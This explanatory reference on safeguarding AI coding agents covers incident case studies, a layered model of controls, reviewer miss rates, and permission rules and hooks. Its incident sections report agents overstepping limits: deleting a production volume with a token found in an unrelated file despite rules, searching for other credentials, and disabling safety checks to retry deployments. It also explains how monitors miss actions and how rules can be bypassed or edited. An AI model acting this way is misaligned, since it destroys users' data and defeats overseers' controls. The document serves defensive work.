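An approval prompt might not have helped, since Grigorev knew that the agent was about to run `terraform destroy` and didn't object. Deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse to delete a database until someone turns the setting off, would probably have saved the data. An agent with enough rights could turn it off, but that would take a separate, deliberate step. Deletion protection wouldn't have saved the servers, but Grigorev rebuilt those fairly quickly.

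### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. In April 2026, Cursor's agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the volume. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

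Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. He wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Railway disputes this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes narrower tokens for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that this token had far more access than its job required.

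Even if the token for managing domains had been limited to the production environment, it might still have been able to delete the production volume, because limiting a token to one project or environment doesn't necessarily limit what it can do there. A token that could change only domains would have prevented the deletion, as would keeping the token out of any file the agent could read.

Crane doesn't say which run mode Cursor was in, but he says that the project's rules and Cursor's own instructions prohibited destructive commands. The instructions didn't stop the agent, just as the freeze didn't stop the one at Replit.

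The backups also appeared to be gone, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars for which the rental firms had no bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite.

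Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but a deletion through its programming interface (API) took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on April 13, and a Railway employee said in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the deletion was permanent. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions, announcing the change on May 1 in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The delay wouldn't have stopped the agent from deleting the volume, but it would have let PocketOS undo the deletion the same afternoon.

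### Cursor: a fake copy of Claude Code

On October 29, 2026, attackers put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace where Cursor users get add-ons. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that up to 5,000 developers were exposed.

The attack began with a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company it used for training and running models. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says that Fireworks exposed the key. The key gave read-only access to stored traces, which are records of past coding-agent sessions. According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), some traces contained passwords or tokens for other services, and the attackers used these to enter more of Cursor's systems. There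 they obtained the credential that let them plant the fake extension.

The extension collected details such as the user's name, Git email address and environment variable names. It also tried to install a backdoor, a hidden way for the attackers to log in later. According to Cursor's first notice, an error in the malicious code made the backdoor fail except in the rare case where someone had started Cursor with administrator rights. Cursor says the attack exposed the traces of fewer than 0.05% of its users.

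Nobody had asked an agent to do anything here, and a cautious permission mode wouldn't have helped, because the malicious code was in the extension itself. Removing credentials from the traces before storing them would have stopped the attack at an early step. Developers could also have avoided the fake versions by waiting a day before installing updates, though this would also have delayed genuine security fixes by a day.

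### Smaller cases inside Anthropic

In one incident that Anthropic logged among its own staff, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a remote Git repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic classes all three as overeager actions. It doesn't say which permission modes the agents were in or how much damage they did.

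Anthropic also published examples adapted from the log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete matching branches on the server, although the user may have meant only local copies. In another, the agent hit a login error and searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. In a third, the agent retried a failed deployment with the safety check turned off. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

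Claude Code's automated reviewer has stopped some actions of this kind. Anthropic describes three:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
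- An engineer asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent reached for a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

In each case, the agent then found a safer method or checked with the user. Anthropic chose these examples for the announcement that made auto mode the default. They show that the reviewer can catch serious errors, but not how many it misses.

### Why a list of incidents can't give a rate

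More cases keep appearing. In September, an agent deleted 48,000 files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved.

To turn 188 cases into a rate, we would need to know how many sessions they came from. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if there were 10 million sessions, and about one in 5.3 million if there were a billion. We also can't conclude from such a list that agents are more dangerous than people, because engineers delete production databases by hand too.

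Incident counts are unreliable because a company that restores its database within an hour may never disclose the accident, while a dramatic loss can produce dozens of articles. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists several press articles on the Kiro outage that drew on the same Financial Times report, along with Amazon's denial.

People also disagree about which incidents to blame on AI. In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages on its shopping site. According to press reports cited in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but no longer did by the time of the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI didn't cause it.

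The Replit deletion is only one case, but it shows that telling an agent to leave production alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Why credentials and recovery may matter more than the permission mode

In all four accidents, the agent had access that its task didn't require. That access made a wrong guess about a staging volume or a state file much more damaging. The Cursor attack also depended on credentials that should not have been in the stored traces.

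Grigorev and Crane each found that the deletion had apparently removed their backups too, and each recovered their data only because the hosting provider had another copy. People and automated reviewers both let some dangerous actions through, and without a separate backup, a single such action can permanently destroy a database.

This conclusion calls for some caution because public cases make excess credentials and missing backups look more common than they are across all agent mistakes. We would probably never have heard about the PocketOS accident if the agent had been unable to find a powerful token, or about Grigorev's if he had been able to restore his database in five minutes. The permission mode may also have mattered in cases where nobody reported which mode was in use. At PocketOS, for instance, a prompt would have given someone a chance to refuse the deletion.

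Backups also can't undo a leak, such as an agent publishing a confidential report or an attacker copying a password. Limits on access help with both leaks and deletions, which is a good reason to start with them.

| Case | Cause | Excess access | Permission mode | Outcome | Control that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Overeager action during a freeze | Production database | Apparently the product's default | Data recovered | Separate development database |
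| Amazon, December 2025 | Disputed: the agent's choice or user error | Misconfigured cloud role | Kiro asks by default; actual setting unclear | Reported 13-hour interruption | Narrower role |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Honest mistake about a state file | Rights to delete another project's infrastructure | Not stated | Data restored after 24 hours | Deletion protection, for the database |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Overeager action and a wrong guess about staging | Account-wide token | Not stated | Data recovered, apparently in full | Token unable to delete volumes |
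| Cursor marketplace, October 2026 | Attack with stolen credentials | Credentials in stored traces | Not relevant | Up to 5,000 developers exposed | Removing credentials from traces |
| Anthropic, remote branches | Overeager action after a misread instruction | Right to delete remote branches | Not stated | Branches deleted; recovery not stated | Server rule against deleting branches |

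## How should the layers of control be named and separated?

Vendors and researchers often describe their controls as "layers", but they count different things. A team that adds up layers from several documents may count one control twice, or rely on two that fail together. Naming each layer after whatever enforces it is safer and gives eight layers, from the model to the log. A second layer is mainly useful if it catches what the first one misses, and in Anthropic's tester study, people caught very little that the automated reviewer had missed.

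### What people mean by "layer"

OpenAI describes two layers in Codex: the sandbox mode, which limits what commands can do, and the approval policy, which determines when Codex has to ask. Microsoft also counts two in VS Code, approvals and sandboxing. Anthropic describes "two layers of defense" in Claude Code's auto mode, but neither is a sandbox. A probe scans files, web pages and command output for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and the automated reviewer checks what the agent is about to do.

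*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, finds four layers in Codex: permission rules, hooks, a model reviewer and the sandbox. An earlier edition, from April, described only the rules and the sandbox. The study is a different work from the similarly titled paper by Galster and colleagues.

*Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding agent that developers can embed in other software. Its layers of control are divided by type of action, with one each for file edits, shell commands, skills and calls to outside services. The system sends each request to only one layer, so if the shell layer wrongly approves a command, no other layer checks it.

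Google uses the word "layer" in at least two more ways. Google Cloud separates fixed measures, such as a policy engine, from defences that rely on a model's reasoning. A Google guide to building agents lists three layers outside the model: signatures on database writes, an isolated environment for running code, and gateways that check inputs and outputs against fixed rules.

Counting configuration files doesn't help much either, because most of the eight mechanisms that Galster and colleagues list aren't meant to restrict an agent.

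Even two layers can be confusing. The security company NCC Group treats permissions and sandboxing as the two main areas of control, and warns that their interaction makes it harder to understand what an agent may do.

### Eight layers, named by enforcer

A layer should have its own enforcer, so that it can still hold when another layer fails. The following list is this reference's own synthesis, not an industry standard:

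1. The model: its training and the instructions it reads, including context files, influence what it attempts.
2. The harness: it applies permission modes, permission rules and hooks.
3. The reviewer: a person or a second model allows or blocks individual actions.
4. The operating system: it holds commands to the sandbox's limits while they run.
5. The credential issuer: a cloud provider or other service determines what each key or token can do.
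6. The repository and deployment pipeline: the Git server can protect branches, and the pipeline can require tests or approval before a release.
7. The production system: it can refuse or delay a deletion, and backups can reverse one.
8. The log: it rarely prevents anything, but it helps people find the damage and fix the control that failed.

By this count, the four layers in Codex become three, because the harness enforces both the permission rules and the hooks. A team may still want both, since a hook can run checks too complicated for a rule, but the two can fail together. Anthropic documents a type of Claude Code add-on, called a mod, that can approve an action even if a deny rule or a hook has blocked it. By default, mods can't do this on a machine with managed settings or in a session signed in through a Team or Enterprise account.

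Naming layers by enforcer also shows which ones depend on the agent's judgement. A token without permission to delete a database stops an overeager agent and a hijacked one equally well. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, makes this point about controls on an agent's environment, which limit what the agent can reach or change "regardless of its internal logic".

The layers aren't completely separate. The harness has to query the reviewer, act on its response, and start the sandbox. A serious fault in the harness could therefore disable all three layers, but it wouldn't affect the credential issuer, the Git server or the production system.

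### Managed settings are a lock

Managed settings control who can change the other layers. They aren't on the list because they don't check actions. A deny rule for `git push` matches the same commands whether a developer or the company set it, but the developer can't delete the company's rule.

In Claude Code, managed settings generally take priority over command-line options and every other settings file, according to Anthropic. An organisation can also make Claude Code ignore all permission rules except those the organisation sets.

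Locks matter because one person can often turn off several layers at once. Codex, for example, has a single option that removes both the sandbox and the approvals, the two layers OpenAI counts. These layers have separate enforcers, but that helps little if a developer in a hurry can switch both off.

Some managed settings are defaults that developers can change. In VS Code, an organisation can set the starting permission level for new Copilot sessions, but developers can switch to any level the organisation hasn't blocked. Anthropic similarly describes a managed choice of model as "a starting default, not a lock".

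### Five tests

**Who enforces it?** If two controls have the same enforcer, they belong to the same layer, however different their names are.

**Can the agent edit it?** Many settings and hooks are ordinary files, so an agent with the developer's access could change them unless something prevents it. Codex's sandbox makes a project's `.codex` folder read-only for this reason. In tests of the system that *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) proposes, removing the sandbox let the agent process alter both the stored approvals and the audit log.

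Claude Code's logs have a similar weakness. Anthropic says that in auto mode, the reviewer is supposed to block the agent from writing to the session transcripts. If the sandbox is off, the logs' accuracy may depend on the reviewer blocking those writes.

**Is its decision fixed or probabilistic?** A deny rule produces the same result for the same command, so a team can test it in advance. A person or a model may judge similar actions differently, so the best available description of their reliability is a miss rate. A fixed rule can still have gaps. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the way the agent usually writes a command and isn't a security boundary around the program the command runs.

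The layers of control differ in what information they have. The harness checks the text of a command, and the operating system checks which files and addresses the command tries to reach, but neither has information about what the user wanted. Claude Code's reviewer can judge intent because it has the user's messages and the project's CLAUDE.md. A hosting provider may receive only a valid token and a request to delete a volume. At PocketOS, that request would not have shown that the agent had found the token in an unrelated file.

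**What happens when it fails?** A control can give the wrong answer or stop working. If the reviewer in Codex times out or returns something unreadable, the action doesn't run. Claude Code also denies an action if its reviewer gives no verdict. In auto mode, Claude Code normally prompts the developer in the terminal before deleting a critical directory, such as the home directory, and refuses if nobody answers within two minutes. But according to Anthropic, in May 2026 commands still ran by default if Claude Code's sandbox couldn't start.

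The table gives typical answers, which can change with a team's configuration.

| Layer | Who enforces it | Can the agent edit it? | Verdict | Information it has | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model itself | Context files, often; training, no | Probabilistic | The conversation and files it has read | The agent attempts the action |
| Harness | The vendor's program, usually on the developer's computer | Sometimes; vendors protect many settings files | Fixed | The tool call, including the command's text | The action may run with the developer's full access |
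| Reviewer | A person or a second model | No, but the agent may influence what the reviewer reads | Probabilistic | The proposed action and some of its context | A wrong approval lets the action run; no verdict from the model usually means a denial |
| Operating system | The sandbox | Not from inside, if the sandbox protects its own settings | Fixed | Files and addresses the command tries to reach | Commands may run without limits, or not at all |
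| Credential issuer | A cloud provider or other service | Only with a credential that can change permissions | Fixed | The credential and the requested operation | The agent can use rights its task doesn't need |
| Repository and pipeline | The Git server and release system | Protections, only with administrator rights; some pipeline files, yes | Fixed for automated rules; probabilistic for code review | The branch and the proposed change | A harmful change reaches users |
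| Production system | The database or hosting provider | Only with rights to change its protections | Fixed | The requested change or deletion | The loss is permanent unless a separate backup exists |
| Log | The computer or service that stores it | Yes, if the agent can write to the storage | None; it only records | Events that other layers report | People may be unable to work out what happened |

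### How much does a second layer add?

Suppose one control misses 20% of dangerous actions and another misses 10%. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, together they miss 20% × 10% = 2%. But if the first control also misses everything the second one misses, together they miss 10%, no better than the second control alone.

The combined miss rate of two controls is the first control's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the actions the first missed. People often use the second control's overall miss rate instead, which is correct only if the misses are independent.

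The tester study makes it possible to check this, because people and Claude Code's automated reviewer judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Based on the counts from Anthropic:

- The people missed 910 commands (86.4%) and the reviewer missed 116 (11.0%).
- If the misses were independent, both would have missed 86.4% × 11.0% = 9.5%, or about 100 commands.
- In fact, both missed 110 commands (10.4%).

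Adding a person alongside the reviewer would therefore have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. The main problem was inattention, because even if the people's misses had been independent of the reviewer's, the people would have caught only about 16 of the 116 commands.

People refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of the ones it missed, and this overlap made things worse. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance if every command were different. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one confusing command could account for much of the overlap.

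A more attentive person could catch many of the commands the reviewer missed. In Yan's experiment with everyday tasks, people who reviewed each action caught 59.6% of those that went too far. If someone did equally well on the 116 commands the reviewer missed, about 47 would remain, and the combined miss rate would be 4.5%. People may do worse on technical commands, though. They might also look less carefully if they know a reviewer has already approved an action. The tester study couldn't measure this effect because the people and the reviewer worked separately.

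#### When misses overlap

Anthropic argues that auto mode's two checks "compound" against prompt injection, because planted text has to get past the probe and then lead the agent to take an action that the reviewer accepts without having read the text. This is a good reason to expect the two checks' misses to be fairly independent. But Anthropic gave no miss rate for the probe when it made the argument, so we can't calculate the combined miss rate.

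The argument also doesn't apply to overeager actions. If there is no planted text, the probe has nothing to detect, so the reviewer is the only check. The reviewer missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's March test. The same product can therefore have two useful checks against one cause of harm and only one against another.

Layers can also share a mistake because they use the same information. If a CLAUDE.md file wrongly describes a shared database as a scratch copy, it could mislead both the agent and the reviewer. Shared configuration can have a similar effect. In Claude Code, a permission rule that lets the agent fetch pages from a domain also lets sandboxed commands reach that domain, so one careless rule can loosen both the permissions and the sandbox.

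Some layers don't check every action. In auto mode, most edits to project files skip the reviewer because developers can examine and undo them through version control. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover these edits either, since it applies to shell commands and not to the built-in file tools. Multiplying the miss rates of the reviewer and the sandbox therefore wouldn't give a team the miss rate for these edits.

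#### Choosing a different kind of layer

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts. But Willison wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, rather than add another reviewer to catch what auto mode misses.

The arithmetic supports this for actions a team can rule out completely. At PocketOS, a token limited to web domains would have had a miss rate close to zero for volume deletion, whatever the agent or a reviewer had decided. It would not have stopped a bad change to a domain, so the team would still need other controls for actions the agent's job requires.

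Extra layers can also block harmless actions that the existing ones would allow. If two controls each block 5% of harmless actions, together they block up to 10%. If the extra blocking annoys developers into switching to bypass mode, adding the second control may leave them less protected than before.

### Common confusions

A line in a context file belongs to the model layer and is not a block, even if it contains the word "never". In auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer also reads CLAUDE.md, so it may stop an action that the agent attempts despite the line, but both the agent's compliance and the reviewer's decision depend on a model's judgement.

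An approval prompt determines whether a command starts but doesn't limit what the command can reach afterwards, so it isn't containment. Once a developer approves a shell command, the sandbox, if it is on, has to limit where the command can write.

People also mistake "ask" for "deny". Setting a command to `false` in VS Code's terminal approval rules makes VS Code request approval for the command, not block it. In Copilot sessions, read-only and sandboxed commands can run without a prompt even if a `false` rule matches them. Microsoft calls automatic terminal approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

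The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for its staff and students, says the most common mistake is to assume that the built-in sandbox restricts everything. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover tools from MCP servers, for example, which is easy to overlook.

Backups can cause the same kind of confusion because a snapshot looks like a separate layer from the database. If one credential can delete both, one accident can destroy both, as happened to Grigorev.

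## What can instructions, permission rules and hooks enforce?

A context file only influences what the model attempts, so it can't enforce anything. A permission rule can stop a command that matches a written pattern. A hook can check things the command's text doesn't show, such as which database the command would use, but if the hook crashes, Claude Code normally lets the command through. A team can write all of these itself, usually as files in the repository, so it also has to keep developers and agents from changing them unnoticed.

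### Context files only advise

The 2026 studies of context files found no clear effect on whether agents finish their tasks, and their findings on cost differ. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairings of agent and model on 438 Python tasks. Agent-generated context files slightly lowered the success rate, and developer-written files raised it by 2.4% on average, but neither difference was statistically significant. Agent-generated files increased the cost by 20% to 23%, and developer-written files by up to 19%, because the agents ran more tests and read more files. Descriptions of the codebase's layout didn't help the agents find the relevant files sooner.

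*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found nearly the opposite effect on resource use. With a context file, agents finished in an average of 130 seconds instead of 163 and produced 20% less text.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tried to reconcile the two with 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex went from 59% to 57%. The experiment was small enough that it would often have missed even a 30-point difference, so it rules out little more than a huge effect. Khatri suggests that the earlier studies may have disagreed because a task that is borderline for one agent is often trivial or hopeless for another. That could explain different success rates, but it doesn't explain the costs very well, especially as Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex too.

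In one of Khatri's three repositories, the context file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and attempts with the warning took about a quarter less time. This comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern afterwards. But it makes sense that a file would save money when it contains something expensive to discover, and that repeating what the agent would have found anyway would waste money.

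For safety, it matters more whether agents obey instructions. They follow some well. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 explicit instructions against the commits they applied to. Agents followed 54% of them every time, 37% never, and the rest only sometimes. Another benchmark, *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), found that even the best model complied with only 64% of the repository policies that applied to its work, or 71% when the policies were consolidated.

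Agents may be less likely to follow a prohibition than a rule that adds a step. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on rules from open-source projects, some of which don't accept AI-written contributions. When the researchers quoted such a ban to the agents word for word, three of the four never refused the work, and the fourth refused 10% of the time. Quoting worked much better for a rule requiring agents to disclose the use of AI, which two of them followed about three-quarters of the time.

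The samples were small, so an agent that never refused in 30 runs could have a true refusal rate of up to about 12%. Refusing also meant rejecting the user's whole request, which is hard to get an agent built to complete tasks to do. An instruction not to touch one database leaves the agent other ways to do its job, so agents may obey it more often. Still, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which measures how often agents cross boundaries during coding tasks, suggests obedience varies a lot by type of action. In one group of tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 broke limits on creating files 79% of the time and limits on deleting them 0% of the time.

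A context file is a good place for build and test commands, unusual conventions, and warnings such as the one about the slow test suite. Gloaguen and colleagues advise leaving out anything the README already covers. Prohibitions are also worth including, since each takes only a line and some agents will follow them. But if breaking a prohibition would do serious damage, the team needs to enforce it another way.

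### How Claude Code applies permission rules

A Claude Code rule names a tool and then gives a pattern in parentheses. `Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, so `Bash(npm test *)` covers commands that begin with `npm test`. The asterisk stands for any text, including spaces. `Bash(ls *)` covers only the `ls` command, but without the space before the asterisk, `Bash(ls*)` also covers `lsof`, a different program.

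Agents often join several commands into one line. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks each command separately. The line runs without a prompt only if every command is allowed to run without one, but a deny or ask rule applies if it matches any of the commands.

Since deny rules come first, then ask rules, then allow rules, an exception can only be stricter than the general rule. A team can allow all `git` commands and require approval for `git push`, but it can't deny all `git` commands and then allow `git log`.

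Rules can come from several settings files. For most settings, one file wins. *Stop asking me* (2026), a blog post about Claude Code's permissions, gives the order, from highest priority to lowest:

1. managed settings
2. command-line options
3. the developer's own settings for the project
4. the project's shared settings
5. the developer's personal settings for all projects

Claude Code combines the permission rules from all the settings files, then applies deny, ask and allow to the combined list. If a developer's personal settings allow every `git` command and the project's shared settings allow only `git log`, the agent can still run every `git` command without asking. To tighten the developer's rule, the project needs its own ask or deny rule.

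Claude Code ignores allow rules in a project's shared file until the developer confirms that they trust the folder, but it applies deny and ask rules straight away.

Here is a short set of rules for a team that uses `npm` for tests, `git` for version control and `terraform` for deployment:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git commit *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)", "Bash(terraform apply *)"],
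    "deny": ["Bash(terraform destroy *)"]
  }
}
```

| Command | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Runs | Runs |
| `git commit -m "Fix dates" && git push` | Asks | Asks |
| `terraform plan` | Asks | Goes to the reviewer |
| `terraform apply` | Asks | Asks |
| `terraform destroy` | Blocked | Blocked |

The second command needs approval because of the push, even though the team allows commits. No rule covers `terraform plan`, so the permission mode determines what happens. Anthropic says the deny rule holds in every mode, including bypass mode. The rule would probably have stopped the command that destroyed the DataTalks.Club course platform, because nobody can approve a denied command from a prompt. Grigorev would have had to edit the rule or type the command himself.

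### Rules that allow more than they seem to

The permission rule `Bash(python:*)` covers every command that starts with `python`, because the `:*` ending means the same as a space and an asterisk. As Kapner and colleagues point out, the rule doesn't limit which Python program the agent runs. The agent can write a program and then run it, and that program can do nearly anything the developer's account can do. The same is true of rules that allow Node, a shell, or a tool whose job is to run other commands. Claude Code sets such broad rules aside in auto mode.

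A narrower rule might allow only `python scripts/check_links.py`. This is much better, but the agent could still change what the command does by editing the script, so the team would need to protect that file too.

A misplaced asterisk can also make a rule much broader. An example in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included the allow rule `Bash(git * main)`, which covers `git push origin main` as well as `git merge main`. The example also had a deny rule for `git push`, which would have blocked the push. Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules with an asterisk in that position.

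Some rules allow less than they seem to. In Manual mode, Claude Code still asks for approval before using `find` to delete files or run other commands, even with a `Bash(find *)` rule, so that rule is less dangerous than `Bash(python:*)`.

Kapner and colleagues' scanner missed this exception at first. The second program they had written to check the scanner missed it too, because the same team had built both on the same assumption. They found the error only when they compared their categories with Anthropic's documentation. Anyone who audits permission rules should check the documentation too, because a rule's effect depends on the harness as well as on the program it names.

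### The same rules in other tools

A team that copies its rules from one tool to another can end up with different protections.

| Tool | Which rule wins | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Deny blocks; ask prompts |
| Docker's agent | Deny, then allow, then ask | Deny blocks; ask applies only if no allow rule matches |
| VS Code, terminal commands | `false` over `true` | `false` prompts and doesn't block |
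| Codex permission profiles (beta), files | The more specific path; deny wins a tie | Deny blocks reading and writing |

Suppose the team allows all `git` commands and adds an ask rule for `git push`. Claude Code asks before each push, but the agent described in Docker's *Permissions* checks allow rules before ask rules, so it can push without a prompt.

A profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* denies access to the `Documents` folder but allows writing to one folder inside it. Codex applies this exception. In Claude Code, an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule, so the inner folder would stay blocked.

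VS Code's terminal rules can't block a command outright, since setting one to `false` only makes it require approval. Microsoft directs teams to use a hook if they want to block a command.

People have found ways around pattern matching on commands, and neither Anthropic nor Microsoft calls it a security boundary. Permission rules still help prevent mistakes and many overeager actions, because an agent that isn't trying to avoid a rule will usually write the command in its ordinary form.

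### Hooks can check what a pattern can't

A permission rule can block `terraform destroy` everywhere, but it can't distinguish a database migration on a test database from one on production. The target may depend on an environment variable that doesn't appear in the command, but a hook can look up that variable.

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than thirty events that can trigger a hook, such as the start of a session or a change to a configuration file. The most useful one for blocking actions is `PreToolUse`, which occurs after the model requests a tool call and before the harness runs it. Claude Code starts the hook's script and sends it a description of the call in JSON, a text format for structured data. The description includes the tool's name, its inputs, the current folder and the permission mode. For a shell command, the inputs contain its full text.

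The script signals its decision mainly through its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Code 2 blocks the call, and Claude Code passes the script's error message to the model as the reason. If the script returns code 0 with no output, the usual rules and prompts still apply. The script can also return a decision in JSON. An "allow" decision skips the usual prompt but can't override a deny or ask rule.

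This script refuses migrations against a production host:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
input=$(cat)
command=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command' <<<"$input") || exit 2

if [[ "$command" == *migrate* ]] &&
   [[ "$command $DATABASE_URL" == *db.prod.example.com* ]]; then
  echo "Blocked: do not run migrations on the production database." >&2
  exit 2
fi

exit 0
```

The first lines use a small program called `jq` to extract the command from the JSON. If that fails, the script blocks the call. Otherwise, it checks whether the command contains the word "migrate", and whether the production host's name appears in either the command or the `DATABASE_URL` variable. The script can read the variable because hooks inherit Claude Code's environment.

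These settings tell Claude Code to run the script before every shell command:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Bash",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/no-prod-migrations.sh",
            "args": [],
            "timeout": 10,
            "onFailure": "block"
          }
        ]
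      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Suppose `DATABASE_URL` points to production and the agent tries to run `npx prisma migrate deploy`, which applies pending migrations. The script finds "migrate" in the command and the production host in the variable, and exits with code 2. The migration doesn't run, and the model receives a message explaining why.

The hook won't detect a production address that the migration tool reads from a settings file. It also runs only for shell commands, so a database tool from an MCP server would need a separate entry. A stricter script would follow the principle of fail-safe defaults and block every migration unless the host is on a list of test databases.

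### When a hook crashes or times out

In Claude Code, most hook failures let the action through by default. Anthropic says that if the hook's script is missing, crashes or returns invalid JSON, Claude Code shows an error notice and continues as though the hook had made no decision. The same happens if the script times out, which takes ten minutes for most hooks unless the team sets a shorter limit. A mistyped file name can therefore disable a safety check, and the only sign may be an error notice that the team overlooks.

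A hook that exits with code 1 normally doesn't block the action. A developer might expect it to, because programs conventionally return 1 to report a failure.

Since version 2.1.295, a team can set `onFailure` to `block`, as in the example above, so that a crash or timeout in the hook stops the command. Even without this setting, a failed hook can block the call on Windows computers that don't have Git Bash, and so can a timeout in a hook written as a function in Anthropic's Agent SDK.

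Copilot, Cursor and Codex also support hooks, but they may handle failures differently. Microsoft advises teams moving their hooks to Copilot to review how it handles failures, and warns that a copied hook may receive different tool names and inputs. A hook that checks a field called `command` might find nothing there and approve everything.

Anthropic suggests testing a hook by leaving its script file missing and asking the agent to run a harmless command such as `ls`. This test should work in any of these tools. If the command runs, a broken hook won't protect anything. The team can then test a timeout by adding a long pause to the script.

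### Hook files are code

A hook is a program that runs automatically under the developer's account, often with access to the keys in their environment. Anyone who opens a pull request adding a hook to a shared settings file is asking everyone on the project to run that program. Reviewers should read the hook, and any scripts it calls, as carefully as they would a build script.

They should also look for hooks outside the settings file, such as in skills and plugins. Once someone uses a skill, its hooks keep running for the rest of the session. Hooks can also loosen controls, for example by returning "allow" for commands that would otherwise need approval.

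Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a folder when they open it in an interactive session, but they still need to review later changes. Claude Code normally picks up edits to hook settings automatically, so a colleague's new hook could take effect soon after a `git pull`. Non-interactive runs never show the trust question. Anthropic advises developers to decide what a repository may run before they use `claude -p` on code they didn't write. Developers can also turn off all hooks for that run.

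### Keeping the controls in place

Managed settings stop developers from removing these controls. In Claude Code, a developer who turns off all hooks in their own settings still can't turn off the organisation's. An organisation can also allow only its own hooks and permission rules. This blocks malicious hooks in a repository, but also the project's useful ones. The migration hook above and the project's deny rules would stop working unless the organisation moved them into its managed settings.

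Codex administrators can use a managed file, `requirements.toml`, to list the permission profiles developers may choose. Codex rejects any profile that isn't on the list, including those OpenAI adds in later versions. In VS Code, an organisation can disable particular permission levels and require the sandbox. When an organisation manages Copilot this way, VS Code also turns off its Claude and Codex sessions, so developers can't avoid the restrictions by switching agents in the same editor.

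The agent may also be able to edit the controls. Claude Code treats its settings folder, `.claude`, as protected, but bypass mode skips the prompts for changing it. Deny rules still apply in that mode, so a team can add one for edits to the folder. The rule covers Claude Code's editing tools and the file commands Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the files itself, which the sandbox has to block.

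OpenAI recommends building a custom Codex permission profile by extending the built-in `:workspace` profile instead of starting from scratch, because this keeps the project's `.codex` folder read-only.

Managed settings also help here. If the agent deletes a deny rule from the project's file, the organisation's copy of the rule still applies.

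## What has to be enforced outside the agent?

Deny rules and hooks can fail along with the harness. The most important limits on files, network addresses, credentials, releases and deletions therefore have to come from systems the agent doesn't control: the operating system, the cloud provider, the Git server and the database.

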